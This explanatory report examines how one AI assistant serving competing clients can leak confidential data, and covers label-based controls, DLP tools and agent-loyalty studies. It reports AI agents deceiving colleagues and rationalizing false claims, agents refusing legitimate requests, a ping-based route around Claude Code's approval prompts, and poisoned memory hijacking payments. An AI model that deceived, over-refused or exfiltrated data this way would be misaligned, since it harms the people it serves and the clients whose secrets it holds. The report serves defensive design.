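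On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any human approval, and it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Kolluri and colleagues assumed a person would approve every request in a task that the agent went on to complete. The results therefore show how often the agent would interrupt Mara, but not whether she would notice a request she should refuse.

An assistant with persistent memory needs to carry labels from one request to the next, and neither system was built mainly to do that. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem. In its example, an agent saves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's bank details, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent's memory doesn't record that the invoice came from an untrusted source, the agent may pay the attacker.

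SPA saves the label with the data. For each new request, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and it receives descriptions of saved items but not their contents. Software checks the whole plan and rejects it if any step would break a rule. The check includes decisions that depend on secret data, so it can catch some of the indirect leaks that FIDES allows. If the plan passes, the software retrieves the saved items with their original labels and carries out the plan exactly as written.

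This would suit Mara's assistant well. A note from January would keep the label {Mara, Alder} in February, so a plan that used the note in Birch's forecast would fail the check. But the descriptions of saved items need care, because one that read "Alder's 10% price cut in March" would reveal the price cut to the model even if the item's contents stayed hidden.

With the rules on, hijack attempts succeeded 0.0% of the time on the ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 0.2% of the time on a new version in which later requests depend on earlier ones. But the rules again sharply reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack, from 53.0% to 29.0% on the ordinary tasks and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the new version. The agent still retrieved the item it needed from memory in 89.9% of cases, compared with 95.4% without the rules.

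None of the three papers tests accidental leaks between two clients of the same user. Mara might lose less useful work than these figures suggest, because Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to the rule about untrusted data. The travel tasks in the FIDES tests also suggest this. Many needed only the confidentiality rule, and the ordinary agent did about as well with the rules on (73%) as off (70%). But those tasks never required sending confidential data to the wrong person. The confidentiality rule would block more in Mara's work, where two clients' files concern the same market.

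She would also need a stricter version of that rule than PRUDENTIA has, one that checks the permitted readers every time the agent sends data. PRUDENTIA lets an agent send data to someone outside the set of permitted readers if only trusted content influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user probably wanted the disclosure if no attacker was involved. But if Alder's plan is in a folder that Mara trusts, such an agent could send it to Birch by mistake without breaking any rule.

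### Labels spread until somebody removes them

On Monday morning, Mara asks her assistant to plan her week. It reads messages from all three clients, and the label on its context shrinks to {Mara}. When she asks it to suggest a meeting time to Cedar, the software refuses, even though the message would contain only a day and an hour. Kolluri and colleagues note that an agent's context label can quickly become too restrictive in this way.

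One solution is to redo the work with less information. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which inputs influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those inputs alone. Mara's software could use a simpler rule and drop every document that the recipient isn't allowed to read. For Birch's forecast, it would drop Alder's plan and rerun the task. The new forecast would be about 100,000 units, labeled {Mara, Birch}, so the assistant could send it.

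Other cases need declassification, a deliberate decision to release labelled information more widely. Rushby describes a military system in which information can move freely from lower to higher levels of secrecy, but down only through a trusted component called the Downgrader. The safety of the whole system then depends on the Downgrader, so it helps to keep that component simple.

The busy/free view of Mara's calendar is a good candidate for a fixed rule, because a programmer could check in minutes that the short program behind it publishes only when she is busy or free. Somebody still has to decide whether her busy hours are safe to release, and they may not be while Alder is secretly negotiating a takeover.

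No simple program can decide whether a forecast is safe to release. Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of PRUDENTIA because the right decision depends heavily on the situation. Their agent asks the user to approve individual actions instead.

The user's approval is enough when the user owns the information. Mara doesn't own Alder's price plan, so her approval shouldn't be enough to send it to Birch. The software would need a record of who can release each item. If a forecast is based on both companies' files, only Alder would have to consent before Birch could have it, because Birch is already allowed to read its own records. Sending the same forecast to Cedar would require consent from both Alder and Birch. Asking for consent can also reveal information, because a request to use Alder's plan in a forecast for Birch shows Alder what Birch is working on.

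Frequent requests for approval are also risky. Costa and colleagues mention confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. If the software asks Mara to approve 30 harmless messages a day, she may well approve a harmful one too.

### Missing labels and missing checks

The guarantee depends on correct labels, but most files arrive without any. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. This works for Alder's January email, whose label would list Mara and the person at Alder who sent it. But that label may be too narrow, since the assistant couldn't then send the margin check to Alder's sales director. Widening the label to everyone with an Alder email address would fix that, but would also let the assistant send unannounced prices to the warehouse.

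Files on Mara's own computer, such as "packaging margins v3", are harder to label because they have no sender. The safest default is {Mara}, which keeps them out of everything the assistant sends until she checks them. Labels that employers attach to their own documents could supply some of the missing ones. Labels also go out of date. Once Alder announces its new prices in March, everyone may read them, but the January email will keep its old label unless somebody changes it.

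Mara's own instructions can also leak information. By default, FIDES treats what the user types as public, on the assumption that instructions contain no secrets. If she types "allow for a 10% price cut at Alder in March", FIDES will let the assistant send that sentence to anyone. Costa and colleagues' design allows other labels for the user's messages, so Mara could label everything she types in a Birch session {Mara, Birch}. That would keep her words from Cedar, but Birch could still read anything she typed about Alder.

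The software also has to check every way data can leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could contact outside computers, but not before running "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable. An attacker could obtain a secret by having the agent include it in an address it looked up. Mara's assistant would have a similar gap if the software checked emails and web searches but not calendar invitations or the names of shared files.

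The rules can also be wrong, even if the software enforces them perfectly. If Mara mistakenly lists Birch as a permitted reader of Alder's folder, the software will let Birch read every file in it.

### Labels for purpose

A correct label can still permit a wrong use. The combined label {Mara} stops the assistant from sending Birch the 92,000 forecast, but it lets the assistant produce the forecast and show it to Mara, who can then type the number into an email herself. Alder objects to Mara using its plan for Birch, but the label only records who may read the result.

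One reply is to add a second label that lists the purposes for which the assistant may use a file. Each task would have a purpose too, and the software would let a file into the context window only if the task's purpose was on the file's list:

purpose(task) ∈ purposes(file)

Alder's price plan might have the readers {Mara, Alder} and the single purpose "Alder's pricing". The software would then keep the plan out of a task called "Birch's forecast", so the assistant could never calculate 92,000, even if only Mara would see it. The software checks a file's purpose when it enters a task and checks the permitted readers when a result leaves.

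Brewer and Nash's model already contains something similar. They gave each file a third label and each program a list of labels, and a program could open only files whose third label was on its list. They were concerned that someone might have permission to use a spreadsheet program on one company's data but not on another's. Replacing "program" with "task" turns their restriction into a simple rule about purpose.

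If each client has only one purpose, the rule separates data just as a separate session for each client would. It adds protection when the same person or company could use a file for several purposes. Mara may read Alder's plan, but a purpose label would keep it out of a task about her own savings, where it could lead her to sell her Alder shares before the price cut becomes public. The rule could also let the assistant use Cedar's patient bills to correct invoices but not for a fundraising campaign, even though both tasks are for Cedar.

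The weak point is that somebody has to state the purpose of each task. The language model shouldn't do it, because it might choose whichever purpose gives access to the most useful files. Mara could choose from a short list before each task, but the software would have to rely on her choice, just as Datta and colleagues' program relied on a human to state a hospital's purpose. Some requests also have no single purpose. Planning her week involves all three clients, so it would need its own purpose, with access to dates and deadlines but not to price plans.

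Purpose labels control what the assistant does with Alder's files, so they prevent the accidental use of a secret that Mara didn't know was involved. Like the other safeguards, they can't control what she types in from memory.

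## What can each employer detect and block?

Labels and sessions inside Mara's assistant protect Alder only if Mara sets them up. On its own systems, Alder can use data-loss prevention (DLP) tools to detect or block sensitive data on its way out. These tools can stop the price file itself from being sent to the wrong place. They are much less likely to catch a summary of the file, and they will almost certainly miss a forecast that used the file.

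### How DLP software recognises a secret

The simplest method is pattern matching, which searches text for anything with a known form. It suits Cedar best because an NHS number, for example, has ten digits, the last of which is calculated from the other nine. About ten in eleven random ten-digit numbers fail that check, so the software can ignore them. A price plan has no such form. Alder could flag every message that contains both "price" and "March", but at a packaging company that would include a lot of ordinary email.

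Document fingerprinting checks outgoing text against a particular file. In one common version, the software splits the file's text into short overlapping runs of words and converts each run into a number called a hash. It then does the same to outgoing text and counts the matches. Suppose Alder's plan contains the sentence "We will cut all carton prices by 10% from 1 March", which has nine three-word runs. If someone changes "from 1 March" to "in March", six of the nine still match, and the software would probably recognise the sentence. If an assistant rewrites it as "Cartons will be a tenth cheaper from the spring", none of them match.

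A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that staff or software attach to a file. DLP rules can stop anyone from emailing a file with that label outside the company, and some labels also encrypt the file so that only named people can open it. The label stays on the file if someone rewords its contents, but it might not carry over if they copy the contents elsewhere. If Mara's assistant writes a note about the file in its own memory, the note won't have the label, whereas information-flow control would pass the label on to the note.

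Labels also help only with files that have them. Cyberhaven's *Governing the Autonomous Enterprise* cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which only 32% of respondents had mapped and were monitoring more than three quarters of their sensitive data. Cyberhaven sells DLP software, so it benefits if companies worry about unmonitored data.

### Following Alder's price plan

A company can run these checks in three places. Software on a laptop can watch what the user copies, pastes and uploads. A gateway on the company's network can inspect outgoing traffic and stop people from signing in to some cloud services with personal accounts. The cloud services the company uses, such as its email system, can check each message and log who opened which file.

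Suppose Alder has all three, and Mara works at home on her own laptop.

| Step | What Alder can detect | What Alder misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alder emails the price file to Mara | The label, the fingerprint and the recipient | Nothing yet |
| Her assistant opens the file | A log entry in Mara's name, if the mailbox is one that Alder runs | Whether Mara or her assistant opened it |
| The assistant summarises the plan | Nothing, unless the assistant runs inside Alder's cloud service | The summary, which has no label and few matching words |
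| The assistant saves a note | Nothing | The note, which is in Mara's account with the AI company |
| The assistant drafts Birch's forecast | Nothing | The draft and the email to Birch |

Alder's tools work properly throughout. They allow the file transfer because Mara is an approved recipient, and the plan is then on systems that Alder doesn't run.

The log entry also may not show whether a person or an AI tool opened the document. *"The risks of AI spread faster"* (Moore, 2026) reports that workers are giving AI tools their logins and even their passwords. If Mara did this, Alder's records would show that she had read the price plan on a Tuesday evening, when her assistant had actually found it while searching for something else.

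Alder could protect the plan better by giving Mara a laptop and keeping the plan on it. The software could then detect when she pasted the file's text into a personal assistant and block the paste, though she could still type "10% in March" from memory.

DLP software can also look for unusual behaviour. Cyberhaven recommends alerts for an agent that contacts a service it has never used or sends far more data than normal, and considers such behaviour a stronger signal than any single content match. These alerts would help if an assistant uploaded Alder's whole finance folder. They would be less likely to flag Birch's forecast, because it is a short document that Birch asked for and Mara sends it to an address she writes to every week.

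A leak in 2026 shows how personal accounts and changes of format can defeat a company's checks. AI coding agents posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots, some showing billing records, to public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The leak affected more than 300 organisations (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). Developers had asked for before-and-after pictures of a change, but GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach pictures, so the agents created public folders for the screenshots and linked to them (Heaton, 2026, *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*).

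The security company Glow, which found the leak, says 93% of the cases were under an employee's personal username. A company that checked only its own area of GitHub would have missed those cases. Tools that search text for passwords also don't look inside screenshots.

### Alder can't follow the plan, and Birch can't recognise it

The leak to Birch happens between Mara and Birch, and Alder has no right to inspect the records of either. Mara's assistant holds Birch's files, the names of Cedar's patients and her own private conversations, so she has good reason to refuse if Alder asks to search it.

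What Alder can observe is how Birch behaves. Suppose Alder starts by thinking there is a 5% chance that its plan has reached Birch. In February, it hears that Birch is cutting production. If Birch knew about the plan, it would do this 90% of the time, but it would also do it 20% of the time for other reasons, such as a weak economy. The chance of a leak is then:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%

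Alder has more reason to worry than before, but an innocent explanation is still about four times as likely.

Birch's DLP tools look for Birch's own secrets going out, not Alder's coming in, and a spreadsheet containing the figure 92,000 looks like any other forecast. To recognise Alder's text, Birch would need Alder's fingerprints, which could reveal the secret. With the three-word runs in the example above, Birch could hash "prices by 1%", "prices by 2%" and so on, and get a match on the tenth attempt. The companies could instead give their fingerprints to a neutral auditor. The auditor could detect copied sentences but not the forecast, which shares no words with the plan.

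Birch can make one check without any information from Alder. Its staff can redo the forecast from Birch's own sales records, get about 100,000 units, and ask why Mara's figure is lower. But the harder they look for an explanation, the more likely they are to guess the price cut. It would be safer for Birch to agree with Mara in advance that it will use only forecasts it can reproduce from its own records, and will send back any others without investigating. Birch would still have seen the lower number, but it wouldn't have planned its production around it.

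### A personal Copilot subscription on work documents

Microsoft's multiple account access partly solves this problem by basing an assistant's access on the account that opened the file. Suppose Mara pays for Copilot herself and has work accounts at Alder and Birch. She can sign in to Excel with her personal and work accounts, open Alder's price plan through her Alder account, and use her own Copilot on it.

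Microsoft applies the data protection of the account that opened the file, whichever account pays for Copilot. When Mara opens a file with her Alder account, Alder's permissions, labels and DLP rules therefore still apply. Alder's web search setting also applies, so if Alder has turned off web searches for Mara, her own subscription doesn't turn them back on.

Copilot can also do less with a personal subscription than with a licence from Alder. It can edit the open document and answer questions about it, but it can't search Microsoft Graph, which connects an organisation's emails, files, chats and calendars. Baroudi (2025) states in a Microsoft blog post, *Employees can bring Copilot from their personal Microsoft 365 plans to work*, that Copilot can work only with the open document. According to Microsoft's help page for workers, however, it can also draft text from other documents that the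 user selects and already has permission to open.

The feature is on by default for commercial customers, but an administrator can switch it off for everyone or for particular users. It is always off in Microsoft's US government clouds and in the version of Microsoft 365 that 21Vianet operates.

When Mara works on Birch's forecast in a Birch document, Copilot can't search Alder's files. This blocks three of the five routes from Alder to Birch, because Copilot can't take the plan from those files and then state it, use it or hint at it in a refusal. If Mara pastes in a paragraph from Alder, all three routes reopen. Alder can close the web-search route while she works on its files, but only by turning web search off.

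Recall from memory is harder to judge because Microsoft's documentation for the feature doesn't cover whether Copilot could remember something from Alder's document and bring it up in Birch's. Baroudi writes that prompts and answers about work files stay private to the organisation, which suggests that Copilot shouldn't do this. Mara could check with an invented price plan, as with any other assistant.

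Alder's switch also affects only Copilot. If Alder turns the feature off, Mara can still open the emailed file on her own laptop and give it to ChatGPT or Claude. Baroudi presents the feature as a safer alternative to tools employees would otherwise bring to work. For Alder it probably is, since a personal ChatGPT account wouldn't apply Alder's labels or appear in its logs.

### When the controls fail

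These protections depend on Microsoft's software enforcing the labels, and it failed to do so in early 2026. Copilot Chat summarised emails marked confidential, even though organisations had set up labels and DLP policies to prevent this. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the fault was first identified on 21 January. It affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes, though a sent message may include the emails it replies to. Microsoft fixed the fault with a configuration update for business customers worldwide, according to DIGIT.

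Those folders belong to the user, so the summaries would normally have gone to someone who could already read the emails. But Alder may be happy for Mara to read its plan and unhappy for an assistant to process it, and that is the distinction it cares about most. If she had replied to the January email from an Alder account, her Sent folder could have contained the whole exchange, including the price cut. Alder's administrators would have found nothing wrong with their labels and policies.

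Information can also reach the wrong people without leaving the company, and checks on outgoing data don't prevent this. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta followed faulty guidance from an internal AI agent and made sensitive company and user data visible to staff who wouldn't normally have access. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the exposure lasted about two hours and set off a "Sev-1" alert. Accounts differ on what the agent did. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, says the agent acted without approval. In Knowles's account, a person with enough access to make the change followed the agent's advice, much as Mara might send Birch a forecast without asking what went into it.

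### Ban personal assistants or approve one?

Alder could forbid Mara to use a personal assistant for any of its work. The ban would need only one sentence in her agreement, but Alder would have trouble enforcing it on a laptop it doesn't own.

There is little direct evidence on whether people obey such bans. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes a survey by the security company BlackFog in which 47% of security leaders reported that AI tools had exposed sensitive data. BlackFog also found that companies know too little about what staff share with AI tools, including approved ones. The 47% figure doesn't show how many of the exposures involved banned tools. The directors' survey described earlier doesn't answer the question either, because most of the directors had no company guidance to disobey.

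People have a motive to ignore a ban. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), which uses data from 222 companies, finds that nearly 40% of interactions with AI tools involve sensitive company data. If that is roughly right, a strict ban would interrupt much of what people now do with these tools.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose every worker would use an approved assistant if they had one, and that a worker who secretly uses a personal assistant is *k* times as likely to leak something. If a share *s* of workers break the ban, the ban leads to fewer leaks only when:

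s × k < 1

If secret use is three times as risky as permitted use, a ban works better only if fewer than a third of workers break it. Nobody seems to have measured either number. The case for a ban is also a little weaker than this calculation suggests, because workers who obey it lose the assistant's help.

An approved assistant can still reveal confidential information. Bloomberg Law gives the example of an intern who asks the company's own AI tool about strategic priorities and gets a list of acquisition targets from old board minutes, because nobody has limited what the tool can show an intern.

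Who pays for the assistant also matters. One administrator who commented on Baroudi's post had turned off multiple account access almost immediately, partly because it would pressure staff to spend their own money to keep up. Others objected that Microsoft had switched it on without asking. Another commenter saw no problem and compared it to buying a better headset than the standard one. The money objection is strong for employees but weaker for Mara, who buys her own tools anyway.

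Mara's privacy is a better argument against enforcing a ban. To find out whether she obeys it, Alder would have to monitor her laptop. Cyberhaven sells a browser extension for contractors' devices that traces uploads, downloads, and copying and pasting. Unless Alder could limit the extension to its own files, it might record Mara pasting in Birch's order book, correcting a Cedar patient's bill or asking about her own health. Alder would then receive other clients' secrets. Birch and Cedar would have good reason to forbid the monitoring, and they couldn't reasonably ask to install their own.

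An account that Alder supplies, or a personal one tied to Alder's files the way Microsoft's is, needs much less monitoring. Alder can log what Mara asks about its documents and doesn't need to see anything else. She should assume Alder can read those questions. Baroudi confirms that an employer's audit logs can include the prompts and answers even when the worker pays for Copilot. Alder can also block memory exports from an account it manages.

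Alder should therefore name one assistant that Mara may use for its work and forbid her to put the price plan into any other. Cedar could reasonably be stricter and keep patient records out of every assistant it doesn't run itself. Its patients never agreed to Mara's arrangements, and because NHS numbers have a fixed format, Cedar is more likely than Alder to notice when someone breaks the rule.

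## What should the assistant do when two employers' interests conflict?

Alder wants its March price cut kept secret, and Birch wants the best spring forecast it can get. An assistant that knows about the cut can't fully satisfy both. What it should do depends first on whom it works for.

### Whose agent is it?

**The assistant could serve Mara alone, and she would answer to her clients for what it does.** Agency law, which governs people who act for others, supports this view. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes the standard US definition, under which an agent and a principal both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Alder and Birch have no such agreement with Mara's assistant and may not know it exists. Courts can also penalise Mara but not software.

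AI developers' published rules also fit this view. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how the company wants Claude to behave and recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (who build products on Claude) and users. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat those instructions as information, not commands. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar "chain of command" for conflicting instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Neither scheme gives a user's clients a separate place.

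The weakness is that an assistant devoted only to Mara might use Alder's plan to impress Birch on her behalf.

**The assistant could owe each employer a duty while doing that employer's work.** If Mara hired a junior analyst to check Alder's margins, Alder would expect the analyst to protect its plan, even though Mara pays the analyst. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational assistants should have fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that lawyers owe clients. Such duties usually exist because one party can take advantage of another, and Alder is exposed in that way.

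Erickson acknowledges that no such duty of loyalty currently applies to conversational AI. To the objection that a tool can't owe anybody loyalty, Erickson replies that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy it. But the argument depends on assistants presenting themselves to users as trusted advisers, and Alder has never talked to Mara's assistant. Full duties of loyalty to both employers would also conflict over Birch's forecast.

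**The assistant could follow whichever organisation supplied the data.** Alder knows best which of its plans are sensitive, and software can enforce Alder's wishes by labelling its files. This works well for deciding where Alder's data may go, but badly as a general rule about whom to obey. Alder, or anyone else, could then control the assistant by sending Mara a document with an instruction such as "do no more work for Birch".

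The best answer combines parts of all three. Mara gives the instructions, and each client limits how its own information can be used. This fits Askell and Carlsmith's distinction between principals, whose instructions Claude should follow within limits, and third parties, whose interests it should still consider. Mara can't authorise the assistant to break her promise to Alder, just as instructions to a human agent never override the law.

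The answer changes if Alder provides the assistant. Alder would then be the operator and Mara the user. Claude would normally accept Alder's restrictions, even if Alder gave no reason for them. Anthropic assigns these roles by a party's position in the conversation, so the same company can be a principal in one account and an outsider in another.

Memory complicates this because the assistant can remember one client's facts while working for another. OpenAI announced its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. But to help Mara, the assistant also needs to know whose information it may use, which it can't learn just from understanding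 what she wants.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. KIberblick's *OpenAI’s Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### How loyal are current agents?

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests whether agents stay loyal under pressure. Each task gives an agent a briefing from its principal, including facts and limits to keep private. Another language model then plays an outsider who flatters, hurries or questions the agent. In one example, the agent is selling a used car and must not reveal the lowest price the seller would accept.

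The main comparison used 36 tasks, each with three versions of the agent's instructions, and repeated the whole set five times. An agent failed if it leaked a secret, gave way on its principal's position or refused a legitimate request. Nine of the 13 models failed at most 19.5% of the time, one failed 46.0% of the time, and the other three failed between 53.6% and 75.3% of the time.

A test that counted only leaks would have ranked the three least useful models first. They leaked something in only 3% of conversations but refused legitimate requests in 67%. The nine better models leaked something in 12% and refused legitimate requests in 14%. On 24 new tasks, their leak rate rose to 18%.

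Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for agents. One is to decline without listing what is secret, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is a history to share. The rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but they didn't help the three models that refused too much. They also made one model refuse its own principal, apparently because it mistook the principal for the outsider. In a separate set of 12 tasks, this happened nine times. Tagging each message to identify its reader reduced that to three. Mara's assistant would need a more specific tag, because "client" could mean Alder or Birch.

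Li and Shi conclude that there is a structural trade-off between leaking information and refusing too much. Their evidence comes mostly from retraining small models with about 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out a better balance in larger ones. But they also cite a similar case at Anthropic, where training Claude Opus 4.7 to handle business and hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. Without that training, Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam.

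Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) as negotiators over refunds, bills and sales. The benchmark automatically checks five duties from agency law: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, honesty towards the principal (the party the model represents) and diligence. The models breached at least one duty in 48% of the deals they reached. Individual models revealed their principal's limit in between 2% and 80% of negotiations.

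Liu also measured how much a negotiator loses from such a leak. A simple rule-based negotiator won 70% of the available gain on average, but nothing when it added one sentence stating its limit. Liu programmed the other side to exploit every disclosure, which today's AI negotiators often fail to do, so the usual loss is probably smaller.

Both benchmarks have one principal facing an outsider, but Birch is also Mara's client and isn't trying to trick her. The closest match is a category in Li and Shi's test where the principal holds other people's secrets, as a mediator does. In that category, an agent can fail without revealing anything about its own principal.

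### What agents say when the real reason is secret

If Mara's assistant turns down Birch's forecast, Birch may ask why. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studied this kind of pressure in a simulated company chat, where four employees leave their agents to divide up the work. Alice and Carol have each told colleagues in confidence that they refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment. One of them has to join his project, and neither of their agents knows that the other employee has the same objection. The agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for "the actual obstacle".

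An agent in this position can't be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the other project all at once. Taraz and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with three levels of confidentiality instruction, using 140 agents at each level.

| Instruction to keep secrets | Revealed the objection to Bob | Made a false claim | Misdirected without a false claim | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
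| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Medium | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

Misdirection here means presenting a true consideration as if it were the real reason. The strong instruction almost eliminated disclosure, but about 69% of the agents that received it misled their colleagues, compared with 59% of those given no instruction.

The agents mostly cited scheduling or claimed that their employee was better suited to the other project, but Alice and Carol were both better prepared for Bob's project. Some agents admitted this and described the other project as a chance to learn. Under the medium instruction, 41 agents made false claims, but only eight of the claims were completely invented. The rest usually started from something true, such as real past work, and drew a false conclusion. In 20 cases, the model had acknowledged in its written reasoning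 that the claim was false, and in 18 of those it then rationalized the claim.

Telling agents never to lie didn't help. In a test with five of the models, 30 of 100 agents made false claims when given that instruction, and 28 did without it. Misleading people didn't get the work done either, since only 16 of the 70 discussions under the medium instruction ended with both projects properly staffed.

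The agents that revealed the secret often did so indirectly, by writing that "the pairing" was a problem. Before posting, they tended to check for names but not for what a reader could infer. Mara's assistant could make the same mistake by removing Alder's name from a refusal but leaving in a reference to a rival's prices.

These results come from one scenario, which Taraz and colleagues designed to rule out easy solutions. Mara's assistant has an easier option: it can decline, because Birch can get a forecast elsewhere. Anthropic's rules let Claude decline without giving reasons, as long as it is open about not helping, and Claude should almost never lie. An instruction to be honest may not be enough, so Mara could have ordinary software send a fixed refusal: "I can't take on this request, and I don't give reasons when I decline."

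### A refusal can reveal the secret

Fixed wording doesn't solve the problem if the assistant refuses only when it has something to hide. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 20% chance that Alder plans a price cut. The assistant always declines to forecast when it knows of a cut, and declines 5% of the time otherwise, perhaps because records are missing. If Birch knows this pattern and gets a refusal, the chance of a cut becomes:

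(0.20 × 1) ÷ (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.20 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 83%

Birch can also infer from a completed forecast that the assistant knows of no cut, because the assistant never provides a forecast when it knows of one.

The assistant could hide the pattern by declining harmless requests at random, but to keep Birch's estimate at 25% or lower after a refusal, it would have to decline at least 75% of the forecasts it could safely make.

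A better rule is to decline every forecast of this type, whatever the assistant knows. A refusal is then certain whether or not Alder plans a cut:

(0.20 × 1) ÷ (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 1) = 20%

Birch learns nothing, provided that Mara adopted the rule before Alder sent its plan. If she introduces it afterwards, Birch may wonder what prompted it. The rule must also be broad enough to hide the reason for it. A rule such as "No forecasts when a competitor is about to change its prices" would reveal the secret every time she applied it.

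### Comparing the responses

| Response | What it costs | What Birch could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Start a clean session with only Birch's records | A less accurate forecast | Nothing about Alder's plan |
| Decline every request of that type | The fee and the forecast, even when there is no secret | Nothing, if the rule came first |
| Ask Mara | Her time, and the risk that she decides badly | Possibly something from the delay |
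| Tell both clients in advance | Perhaps a client who objects | That other clients exist and may be rivals |
| Stop serving one client | That client's fees | A lot, if the timing depends on the secret |

**A clean session is the best default for the forecast.** Birch still gets a forecast, and because it is about 100,000 units whether or not Alder plans a cut, Birch's estimate of the chance of a cut stays at 20%. Birch may produce 8,000 units too many, but it would have run the same risk with an adviser who didn't work for Alder.

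It is harder to say whether the forecast is honest, since Mara thinks the true figure will be lower. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to do deliberately worse work while implying that it is doing its best. An assistant in a clean session isn't doing this, because it has nothing to hold back, but Mara comes closer to it. She should state on every forecast, all year, that it uses only the client's own records and public information. A note that appeared only in February would reveal as much as a refusal.

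**Declining by category suits work that a clean session can't make safe**, such as a campaign for Birch to win Alder's largest customers. Mara could refuse all work aimed at a named competitor, for every client, but she would lose some harmless jobs, like comparing two companies' published accounts.

**Asking Mara makes sense when the assistant can't tell which client a file or request belongs to.** An earlier version of the Model Spec from OpenAI (2025) recommends clarifying questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. The assistant should ask somewhere Birch can't read, so not in a chat on an account that Birch provides. If Birch usually gets an automatic answer within two minutes, a four-hour wait is also a clue that the assistant had to ask Mara. Sending all answers at a fixed time each day would hide the delay.

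Mara's answer can resolve a misunderstanding, but she can't consent on Alder's behalf. In a clean session, the assistant doesn't know there is a conflict to ask about, so Mara has to spot it herself.

**Advance notice makes the other responses easier to accept.** Erickson proposes that a fiduciary assistant should disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or refuse the work, and suggests disclosure whenever a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised. Mara's clients already know that she has others, but they may not know that one assistant works on everything. She could write to all three:

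*I use an AI assistant for several clients, some of whom may compete with you. It uses only your records and public information for your work. I may know relevant things that I can't tell you, and I won't say when that is the case.*

Birch can then decide whether a forecast on those terms is worth paying for. If Birch agrees, it has consented to Mara's silence but not to the use of its secrets for anyone else. The notice shouldn't name Alder, because the fact that Alder has hired a finance adviser may itself be confidential. If the assistant emails Birch directly, it should also say that it is acting for Mara. Riedl and Desai explain that agency law encourages this disclosure so that outsiders know who is responsible.

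**Stopping work for one client is the most revealing response if Mara does it suddenly.** Suppose she would always leave Birch on learning of a price cut, and would otherwise leave in only 1% of months. If she resigns in February, Birch's estimate of the chance of a price cut rises from 20% to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01), or about 96%. It would be safer to leave when a contract ends and use a clean session until then. Leaving makes sense if conflicts are frequent, but she must still keep the former client's secrets.

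### Proving afterwards that the information stayed separate

If Alder later suspects a leak, Mara will need evidence that its plan played no part in Birch's forecast. A list of the files the assistant opened isn't enough. The log should record:

- everything that entered the context window for each task, including saved memories, search results and Mara's own messages
- everything that left, including web searches, calendar entries and file names
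- which client each item came from, which rules applied, and every change to either

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. Each evening, Mara's software could combine the day's log with a long random number, compute a hash of the result and send that hash to all three clients. The clients could not work out from the hash what the log contained, or even how many tasks she had done. If the auditor later recomputed the hash and got a different result, it would mean that someone had changed the log.

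This doesn't show that the log was complete in the first place. To check that, the auditor could compare it with the AI company's records. If the company handled 412 requests from Mara's account and her log contains 409, she has to explain the three missing requests.

Alder can safely read the entries for its own tasks. The AI company may hold many of the records for the other tasks, but it has an interest in defending its product, so the independent auditor suggested earlier is a better choice to check them. The auditor would owe confidentiality to all three clients.

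Even the auditor doesn't need to read most of the material. The log can identify each item by a number and a client label, and a program can check that no Alder item entered a task for anyone else. Liu's benchmark shows that a program can check some duties from a log alone, although the benchmark's search for distinctive text would miss the 92,000 forecast.

The auditor would still have to open a random sample to check the labels. If 2% are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Cedar could require the auditor to review its items without seeing patients' names.

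The auditor's report can leak information too. If Alder can request an audit at any time and ask about particular tasks, the answers could show when Mara was working for another packaging maker. The auditor avoids this by giving each client a yes or no every three months, in the same words.

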